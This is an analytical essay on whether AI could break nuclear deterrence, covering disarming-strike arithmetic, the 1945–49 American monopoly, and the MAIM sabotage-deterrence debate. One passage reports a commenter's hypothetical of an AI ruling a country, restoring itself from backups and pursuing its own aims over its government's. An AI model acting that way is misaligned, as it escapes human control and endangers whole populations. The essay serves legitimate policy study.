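| Losing five cities is as bad as losing everything | No chance is high enough |

A leader who counts every weapon as equally damaging would strike at a 2 per cent risk of attack, but one who considers the loss of five cities ruinous would never strike. The square-root assumption is probably more realistic than either of these views, because a rival with only a few weapons left could aim them at the largest cities. Glaser and Fetter estimate that ten warheads, each more than ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, could effectively end economic activity in cities that produce over a third of American output.

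Glaser and Fetter treat a reduction to about that level as meaningful damage limitation, but they think American leaders would do very few things, if any, at the cost of even one city. McGeorge Bundy, who advised presidents Kennedy and Johnson on national security, wrote in 1969 that "ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history". Officials have sometimes confused limiting the damage with removing the deterrent. Defense Secretary Clark Clifford told Johnson that the Soviet Union would lose its deterrent if the United States could cut its own deaths in a nuclear war from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. Glaser and Fetter ask what a leader would do at the risk of 10 to 40 million deaths but not at the risk of 120 million.

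Supporters of damage limitation reply that deterrence might fail whatever the United States does. Global Security Review describes them as believing that it would be irresponsible to give up the means to fight a nuclear war. Green and Long, who studied the Soviet navy's slow response to American tracking, consider damage limitation against China far more technically plausible than Glaser and Fetter do. Glaser and Fetter mainly object that the benefits are small, while pursuing damage limitation strains relations and gives both sides reasons to act quickly in a crisis.

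A capability that reduces the harm from a war can also make war more likely, and the two effects can cancel out. If it halves the harm but doubles the chance of war, the expected harm stays the same. If it cuts the number of equally harmful weapons from 300 to five, the chance of war would have to rise sixtyfold to cancel the benefit. A nearly perfect capability is therefore much easier to justify than a mediocre one, at least if the leader counts only the harm to its own cities, but a state has to pass through the mediocre stage first.

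Wirtz pointed out that a rival would probably disperse its forces in a crisis. If that let 60 of the 300 weapons survive instead of five, the threshold in the equal-harm case would rise from 1.7 per cent to 20 per cent.

Some leaders would accept more damage than others. Pimpale expects authoritarian governments and countries already at war to be more willing to lose a city or two. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that an AI ruling a country could restore its lost copies from backups, and might accept losing 99 per cent of its own side if the enemy lost everything. Such an AI would be pursuing its own aims rather than serving a government, but the essay's author replies that human rulers might also care less about their civilians once machines had taken over the work.

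### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the United States had a nuclear monopoly from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Winter-Levy argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that ethical and political norms helped restrain Washington during this period. American leaders thought the public would not tolerate a surprise attack on the Soviet Union, and they did not want to be the aggressor in a new war.

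They also had very few bombs. The figures below come from *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter on the monopoly years.

| Year | American nuclear weapons | Total explosive power (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

One American missile submarine can now carry more warheads than the whole American arsenal held in 1948. Until mid-1948, only 30 to 35 bombers could deliver an atomic bomb. Assembling each bomb took 39 people nearly two days. All the teams combined could prepare two a day, so 50 bombs would have taken 25 days.

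U.S. planners thought they needed about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) quotes someone present who said Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned the true size of the stockpile. *The inception of the U.S.-led nuclear alliance system* describes a plan from his presidency to drop 133 bombs on about seventy Soviet cities in thirty days, but the United States did not have that many until 1949. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack, and no crew hit its target. The typical miss was about three kilometres, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to be effective. Because the United States could rehearse the attack, it discovered this problem before a war.

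Some officials still wanted the option of striking first. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, describes a December 1947 report that recommended redefining aggression so that the United States could attack an enemy before the enemy inflicted significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that Truman should consider the proposal. In 1950 General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, publicly recommended a preventive war and lost his post. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile adds that preventive war went against a powerful American ideal of never striking first.

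An American atomic attack might not have worked anyway. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a US military study, estimated that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry and might strengthen the population's will to fight. Although Moscow could not bomb American cities, American planners expected its army to be able to overrun continental Europe, including America's allies there, in two to six months.

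The American nuclear monopoly did not make the Soviet Union obedient, either. In June 1948 it cut West Berlin's land links to western Germany. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* argues that fear of the bomb nevertheless kept Moscow cautious. Soviet forces made few preparations for a wider war, and Moscow accepted defeat once the Western powers found a way round the blockade. The chapter acknowledges that there is little direct evidence of how Soviet leaders weighed the nuclear risk during the crisis.

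Truman had moral reasons not to attack and also lacked the means to win quickly, so his restraint is weak evidence of what a leader who could disarm a rival in an hour would do. The 1950s may be a better comparison. Pimpale says the United States then briefly had nuclear primacy over a Soviet Union that already had some nuclear weapons, and it still did not strike. But both cases involve the same democracy in the first years after a world war.

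The comparison with the American nuclear monopoly works better for the pressure to act before a lead ends. According to Asterisk, predictions of how soon other countries would get the bomb were a crucial influence on policy during the monopoly. A government with an AI lead would also have to predict how soon others would catch up, and it would have the strongest reason to use its advantage if it expected to lose it soon.

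### The nuclear taboo and smaller warheads

The nuclear taboo, a moral norm against using nuclear weapons, is one explanation for why no state has used them in war since 1945. In the letters that Lantis and colleagues published, Sauer argues that this norm has strengthened over time. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, refused to consider the nuclear options that the defence secretary had asked about. But America's survival was not at stake in either war, so neither shows whether the taboo would restrain a leader who expected a nuclear attack.

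Pimpale thinks greater accuracy could weaken the taboo. A warhead that lands within metres of a silo needs much less explosive power to destroy it. He estimates that a disarming strike with such weapons might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and he thinks nations are willing to start wars that kill that many. For comparison, Wirtz cites a Cold War estimate that an attack on Soviet nuclear forces with 4,108 warheads would kill or injure 25 to 54 million people.

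Small warheads work only if the attacker knows exactly where its targets are. If it doesn't, it has to bombard an area, and the area a blast covers grows with the two-thirds power of the explosive yield. An attacker that cuts the yield a thousandfold therefore needs 100 times as many warheads to cover the same ground. Pimpale's low estimate of deaths depends on nearly perfect tracking of mobile launchers, which is one of the most doubtful parts of the scenario.

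Fewer deaths might not be enough to overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which applies however many people they kill. A leader might also fear that breaking the taboo would make other states more willing to use their own nuclear weapons. Accurate conventional weapons could avoid the problem, but they would have to be able to destroy hardened silos.

### Damage to the attacker's own harvests

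A large strike could harm the country that launched it even if no rival weapon survived. Soot from burning cities can block sunlight and reduce harvests around the world for years if enough of it reaches the upper atmosphere. Glaser and Fetter write that smaller harvests after a nuclear war could put a billion people at risk of starvation. They cite 2013 and 2015 studies of regional nuclear wars, including one on how a war in South Asia would affect maize and soybeans in the American Midwest.

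The climate damage from a disarming strike would depend on what burned. Small warheads on remote silos would start fewer fires than large ones on naval bases and airfields near cities, and any retaliation against cities would add smoke. Climate damage is therefore a stronger reason not to launch a massive attack than not to launch the precise one Pimpale imagines. But if the precise attack did start large fires, the attacker's expected loss from striking first (*F*) would be above zero even with perfect tracking and a perfect missile shield.

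### A secret strike or a visible threat

Pimpale argues that a country with nuclear primacy would have enormous leverage even if it never attacked, because it could credibly threaten to win almost any war. A secret capability gives no such leverage, since a rival can't give in to a threat it doesn't know about. A country with a secret capability would gain only by attacking, and a single spy could ruin the plan by revealing it.

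Open primacy avoids both problems, but the rival has to believe in it. Suppose the United States wanted to convince China that it could find every Chinese submarine. A list of their positions would be the most persuasive proof, but China would then know it urgently needed to change how it hid them. Without proof, China might not believe the claim. Even obvious superiority doesn't always persuade. Before the 2003 invasion, Saddam Hussein was "very confident" that the United States would not dare to attack Iraq, according to a military report that Lantis cites in the published letters.

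The rival also has to believe that the leader would carry out the threat. Everything that makes a disarming strike unattractive, from the lack of a full test to the risk of famine, makes the threat less credible. The threat could still work on a cautious government, which might concede a great deal to avoid even a 10 per cent chance of losing everything.

American relations with China provide some evidence. According to Glaser and Fetter, the United States could until recently have destroyed the vast majority of China's small long-range nuclear force, although China also had mobile missiles that could reach Japan, Taiwan and Guam. Lantis observes that this superiority neither slowed China's military modernisation nor softened its language towards Taiwan. But the United States never openly threatened a disarming strike to get its way, so this is better evidence of the limits of superiority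 without an explicit threat than of the limits of an ultimatum.

### The nuclear states that remain

A state that disarmed one rival would still leave seven other states with nuclear weapons. An American president might not worry about Britain and France, but a Chinese leader attacking the United States would have to. Pimpale notes that NATO members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, though he thinks it is extremely unclear whether Britain and France would retaliate against China.

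Suppose a leader has a 95 per cent chance of disarming each of the eight other nuclear states, independently of the rest. Its chance of disarming any given two is 90 per cent, and its chance of disarming all eight is 66 per cent. Attacking them one at a time would probably be harder, because every government that saw the first strike would put its forces on alert.

The leader could also run short of weapons, as Wirtz warned. The strike modeled in 2006 used over 1,000 more warheads against Russia alone than the United States had deployed in January 2026. More accurate weapons would reduce the number needed, but China's new silos have added targets. Wirtz also asks, in his letter in Lantis and colleagues, whether the remaining nuclear states might attack American submarines returning to port to reload. Those states would have just seen the United States attack a rival it could disarm.

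Some governments might give up their weapons after such a demonstration. Others would probably try to build more, and countries that had never wanted nuclear weapons would have a new reason to get them. To keep its monopoly, the leader would have to stop all these programmes. No rival's deterrent would hold it back, but other countries would have little goodwill towards it.

### From military victory to political control

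Winter-Levy doubts that technological superiority would bring the worldwide control that Hendrycks and others describe. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he points out that the United States had unquestionable technological dominance in Vietnam and in Afghanistan against the Taliban, but lost both wars after years of trying to impose its political preferences.

These wars show that superior weapons don't guarantee control, but a state with a strategic monopoly would be in a different position in some ways. In both, the United States was trying to keep a friendly government in power against opponents who could hide among the population and wait. A disarmed China would have a government, cities and factories that an attacker could threaten to destroy. The United States and its allies also remade the governments of Germany and Japan after 1945, though both countries had surrendered after years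 of war and large armies occupied them.

Superintelligence could make it easier to occupy a country. Suppose an occupier normally needs one soldier or police officer for every 50 inhabitants. Controlling China's 1.4 billion people would then take 28 million. If AI monitored phones, cameras and payments, and robots did most of the patrolling, the occupier might need only a hundredth as many people, or 280,000. AI might also be very good at telling fighters from civilians, which American forces often could not do in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

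Past wars can't refute this objection, because none was fought with such technology. But surveillance needs working equipment inside the country, and people who know it is there can leave their phones at home or cut the cables. Even after identifying its opponents, the occupier would still have to get people to run power stations and collect taxes, unless machines could do that too. It could instead rule through the existing government and its police, who already have cameras and files, but it would then depend on officials who had good reason to deceive it.

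A leader with more modest aims could leave the rival's government in place and only forbid it to rebuild its nuclear weapons. This would take inspectors rather than an occupying army, but inspectors can miss a real weapons programme or suspect one that doesn't exist. Iraq abandoned its efforts to build weapons of mass destruction in the decade after its defeat in 1991. As Lantis recounts in the published letters, Saddam Hussein kept up the illusion that he still had a programme, and the United States invaded. AI might have detected the bluff. It would also have to detect real programmes in every country that might start one, for as long as the monopoly was meant to last. If the chance of missing one were only 2 per cent a year, the monopoly would have a 36 per cent chance of lasting fifty years.

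## Would rivals sabotage AI projects first?

A state that fears losing its nuclear deterrent may decide to stop its rival's AI programme while the deterrent can still discourage retaliation. Political scientists call this a preventive attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND distinguishes it from a pre-emptive attack, in which a state tries to strike just before its enemy does. A preventive attacker acts because it expects to be worse off if it waits.

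Suppose that a rival's AI project has a chance *m* of leading to domination, that sabotage has a chance *s* of preventing this, and that sabotage has a chance *w* of starting a war. If domination would cost the state *D* and war would cost it *W*, sabotage reduces its expected losses when

m × s × D > w × W.

Suppose also that war would be twice as bad as domination and that sabotage carries a 10 per cent risk of war. If *m* is 50 per cent and *s* is 60 per cent, sabotage looks worthwhile, because 0.30 is more than 0.20. If the government thinks the project has only a 20 per cent chance of leading to domination, the first figure falls to 0.12 and the government should wait. The decision depends heavily on what the government believes about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

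Mueller notes that a country which already had AGI might also attack, to stop others from catching up. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) analysed three scenarios and concluded that preventive war is unlikely overall, but more likely as an attempt to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one. This may be because a state that already has a monopoly knows what it would lose, while a state trying to prevent one has to act on a forecast.

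### Two precedents from the nuclear age

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) cite two cases from the early nuclear age. In one, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. Scholars disagree about whether he would have supported going to war if the Soviets had refused. He held no office, and the US government did not take his advice.

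The second case is stronger evidence because it involved people in power. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities, and in 1963 they sounded out Moscow, which showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers concluded that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack, and China tested one the following month.

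Both cases show that preventive attack can tempt serious people, but neither attack happened. The United States held back even though China had no nuclear weapons at the time. Some governments have attacked the nuclear programmes of countries without nuclear weapons, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981. Sabotaging an American or Chinese AI project would mean attacking a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

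The stakes could also be much higher than in 1964. A Chinese bomb would make China harder to coerce, but nobody expected it to disarm the United States. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing decisive defeat in AI might feel similarly desperate.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could become a form of deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If any state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, using anything from covert interference to physical destruction. They would fear that the leader might use a superintelligence against them, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Expecting sabotage, no state should find it worthwhile to try for a strategic monopoly.

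Hendrycks and colleagues claim that great powers are already close to this situation, because the most advanced AI depends on large data centres that are easy to find and hard to protect. They advise the United States against a Manhattan Project-style crash programme to build superintelligence, because rivals would sabotage it.

They also propose measures to make the threat less likely to cause a war. Governments would tell each other which projects they regard as dangerous and how their responses would escalate. They would open their data centres to inspection and build them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. An AI system might inspect a rival's code and report only whether it complied with an agreement, which would protect the rival's secrets.

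Strangely, under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states would deliberately leave their AI projects open to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a hidden and heavily protected race would cause more panic. They hope MAIM would last for some years, until states could replace it with a system that relies more on verification.

Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the prediction that MAIM will happen from the recommendation that it should. He divides the prediction into three steps:

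- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
- If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. His figures also imply a 17 per cent chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States refuses to back down. These are one researcher's judgements. If each step had an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all three would be 51 per cent, and if each had a 50 per cent chance, it would be 13 per cent.

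According to Delaney, whether sabotage should happen depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence without a slowdown, and how much better or worse a future shared with China would be than one dominated by the United States.

### How the conditions compare with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists seven features that make MAD work and argues that most are absent or doubtful in MAIM. The table covers the most relevant ones.

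| Condition | Under MAD | Under MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can see the danger | Satellites and radars detect missiles in flight | Data centres are visible, but better algorithms may not be |
| They agree on what counts as a danger | A nuclear attack is a distinct event | AI takes over research gradually |
| They can respond in time | Surviving weapons can retaliate after an attack | Sabotage has to come before the project succeeds |
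| The threat is believable | The state that retaliates has already suffered an attack | The saboteur has to attack first |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this comparison is misplaced because MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation. That answers the objection that a state might be unable to retaliate, but relying on pre-emption also makes MAIM less stable. A government with secure submarines can wait until it is sure an attack is real, but if it waits to be sure about a rival's AI, it may lose its chance to stop it.

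### Seeing what a rival is building

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to AI progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that needed far less infrastructure than leading American ones, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. A spy agency that counted only chips could miss the next such advance. It could also mistake a stockpile of chips for a superintelligence project when China was only preparing a national cloud service.

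Suppose that Chinese intelligence assesses a dozen American laboratories four times a year, with a 1 per cent chance each time of mistaking an ordinary project for a dangerous one. Over five years it makes 240 assessments, and the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.91.

Checking each alarm would help, but AI Frontiers points out that a state spying closely enough to monitor a rival's progress could also steal the rival's research, and that the rival has a reason to spread false information that makes its progress look slower.

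Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these problems would exist in any race to superintelligence, and governments would indeed be just as uncertain without MAIM. But under MAIM a government has to be ready to act on uncertain information, so its mistakes are more likely to lead to an attack. If both sides accepted inspections, they would make fewer of these mistakes.

The speed of AI progress also affects what a rival can see. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond. A faster takeoff might surprise China, and a slower one might never give the United States a decisive advantage. MAIM therefore works best if AI improves quickly enough to frighten rivals but slowly enough for them to react.

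### Agreeing on a red line

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a red line at an intelligence recursion, when AI takes over all AI research. This is clearer than a line at "AGI", a term people define in many ways. But AI systems at the leading companies already write code and help make research decisions, so there may be no particular day when human researchers stop mattering. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the leader could approach the line in steps that are each too small to provoke a response.

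David Abecassis, another critic, objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years by most projections, and that inspections could support an earlier red line if necessary.

They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. Delaney adds that Russian pilots don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, but the risk still restrains them.

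Those cases are easier than AI because a state can stay well away from the line without giving up much. A Russian pilot can stay out of NATO airspace, but an American company can't be sure of staying clear of a vague Chinese red line unless it stops improving its models, and it has strong commercial reasons to keep improving them. A vague red line may still deter an extreme project, such as a huge fleet of AI researchers working without human supervision.

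### Stopping a project in time

In one respect, sabotaging an AI project is easier than disarming a nuclear state. A disarming strike fails if a few missiles survive, but sabotage can succeed by causing a delay. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth about 13 months, as the estimate in the earlier discussion of AI leads suggests, a country that lost four-fifths of its computing power would lose about

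13 × ln 5 / ln 16 ≈ 7.5 months

of its lead. That is slightly more than the average American lead over China since 2023. The relationship is very rough, and the country would start rebuilding immediately, but it shows that sabotage could matter without being complete.

Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that either country could do that much damage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he summarises an earlier essay in which he, Mueller and Iskander Rehman argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI depends on a few very large data centres and fragile chip supply chains. The two sides may be thinking of different targets. Disrupting one project at a few sites is much easier than crippling a whole country's AI industry, but the leading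 country could move the project elsewhere.

Over time, the leader could also spread its computing across more sites or protect it better. Delaney notes that this would take time and money and might let China catch up. If so, the threat of sabotage would have narrowed the lead even if no one carried it out.

But MAIM has to last for years, so one successful attack may not be enough. If each attack delayed the leader by six months, a five-year delay would take ten attacks. If each attack carried an independent 5 per cent risk of war, the total risk across all ten would be about 40 per cent. Mazarr and his co-authors point out that if the leader finished its superintelligence between attacks, it might be able to prevent the next one.

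### Making the threat believable

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the state leading in AI could deter sabotage. They say the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American domination later rather than nuclear war now. The United States might also dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff, since Beijing has issued many "final warnings" without following through.

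Threatening to respond in kind would not be enough to deter China, though. Mueller compares the exchange to chess, where a losing player may gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen. A country behind in AI would welcome the destruction of both countries' AI projects. To deter it, the leading country would have to threaten something worse, which would make escalation more likely.

Covert sabotage would be less likely to start a war because the victim might not know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can discourage a project no matter who carries it out. But they also want states to use mild sabotage as a warning that stronger action may follow. Such a warning is much less effective if the victim can't tell who sent it or mistakes it for an equipment failure. Open sabotage avoids this problem, but the victim then has to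 respond publicly.

The leader may also have little reason to give in. The earlier RAND essay argued that a state which halts its AI project loses much the same as one whose rivals destroy it. Suppose that winning the race is worth *G*, that rivals have a chance *s* of stopping the project, and that sabotage costs the leader *C* more than stopping voluntarily would. Racing is better for the leader when

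(1 − s)G > sC.

If sabotage costs the leader only the project, *C* is zero, and racing is better unless sabotage is certain to work. If *C* is as large as *G*, racing is better only when sabotage is less than 50 per cent likely to succeed. *The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong*, a LessWrong post, makes the related objection that MAIM does not lead to a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

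Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival keeps racing. The threat of sabotage could push the rival towards less dangerous research methods and make it spend money on protection instead of progress. If it kept ignoring warnings, other states would learn how determined it was. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM could slow a race, but it is weaker than the original claim that no power would dare to attempt a monopoly.

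Delaney suggests that an agreement to limit AI would be a better way to change the leader's choice. If China were frightened enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also agree to limit its own. The United States could then stop without falling behind, provided each side could check the other's compliance. The threat of sabotage would help bring about the agreement, but keeping it would depend mostly on verification.

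### RAND's case for resilience

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Cold War deterrence was stable because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both being ready to strike first. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, watch the other closely, and protect its infrastructure well enough to survive an attack.

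*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. Mueller has co-written or contributed to several of RAND's responses, including one with Mazarr, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

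MAIM would keep AI projects vulnerable to reassure rivals, while RAND's proposals would protect them to discourage attack. In his 2025 chapter, Mueller acknowledges that a country cannot do both fully. If AI develops gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, protection seems safer because no single project threatens a rival's survival. If one project could produce a strategic monopoly, protecting it would leave negotiation as the rival's only peaceful way to stop it, and a promise not to attack would then be hard to believe.

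Some measures would help in either case. Mueller favours better ways to identify who carried out an attack, which would make covert sabotage less attractive without threatening anyone. Delaney recommends research on verification, which states would need for any agreement to slow AI development.

### Whether AGI would break nuclear deterrence

Rivals have much less reason to sabotage AI projects if nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, treat whether it would survive as the central question of the AGI race. They argue that the winner will not rule the world if deterrence remains intact. But if AGI threatens deterrence, they argue, the race endangers everyone no matter who wins, because nuclear states will take great risks to protect their ability to retaliate.

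Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, respond partly to the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicts that superintelligence will find a rival's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They think he could be right but aren't convinced. Nuclear weapons use fairly simple technology that predates modern computers, and an attacker can't hack a warhead that isn't connected to a network. Goldstein and Salib consider the systems that transmit launch orders a more plausible target.

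They also expect a country that wins the race to gain a great deal even if deterrence holds. It could win more proxy wars, in which rivals back opposing sides without fighting each other directly. The United States, for example, could lose its power to police the world but still be able to defend its own territory. This outcome is close to subnuclear dominance, and a government might think the threat of it serious enough to justify mild sabotage but not a missile strike.

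Goldstein and Salib propose that military and AI experts jointly study whether AGI would break nuclear deterrence, which they consider one of the most important questions for strategic planning over the following two to five years. If the study persuaded governments that their deterrents were safe, it could remove much of the incentive for preventive attack. But if it concluded that AGI would probably break deterrence, publishing it could give a lagging state a reason to act. Goldstein and Salib's article is a short argument rather than a technical assessment, and they say they hope for far more sophisticated analyses.

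### What Washington and Beijing believe

Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence than how fast it actually improves. Hendrycks and Khoja say we should assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the strategic importance of AI as American ones. According to Mazarr, though, most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not think China is approaching a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They see the competition as gradual, think that using AI widely matters as much as having the best model, and expect freely available Chinese models to win influence around the world.

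Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the United States reach AGI first because it expects to be better at using the technology. It would then have more reason to steal American research than to destroy it. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

American policymakers seem more inclined to believe that one country will decisively win the AI race. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* reports that national security circles expect one country to win a sprint to AGI within a few years, a view its author rejects. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that Washington's policymakers and most of its think tanks have adopted this winner-takes-all thinking. Mazarr adds that American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead.

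If these accounts are right, China doesn't expect falling behind to bring the kind of disaster that would justify sabotage, and the United States, which does believe in a decisive victory, expects to win it. That makes Chinese sabotage less likely for now, which fits Burdette and Demelash's finding that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly than to prevent one. But these accounts are outsiders' summaries rather than records of what leaders say in private, and none shows that officials in either country expect AI to overturn nuclear deterrence.

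Russia may have more reason to act than China because it has little prospect of catching up in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in this position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models.

Chinese views could change quickly if a breakthrough convinced Beijing that one country could win the AI race outright. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military power. He doubts that the American government could moderate expectations, because AI companies have strong reasons to raise them to attract investment.
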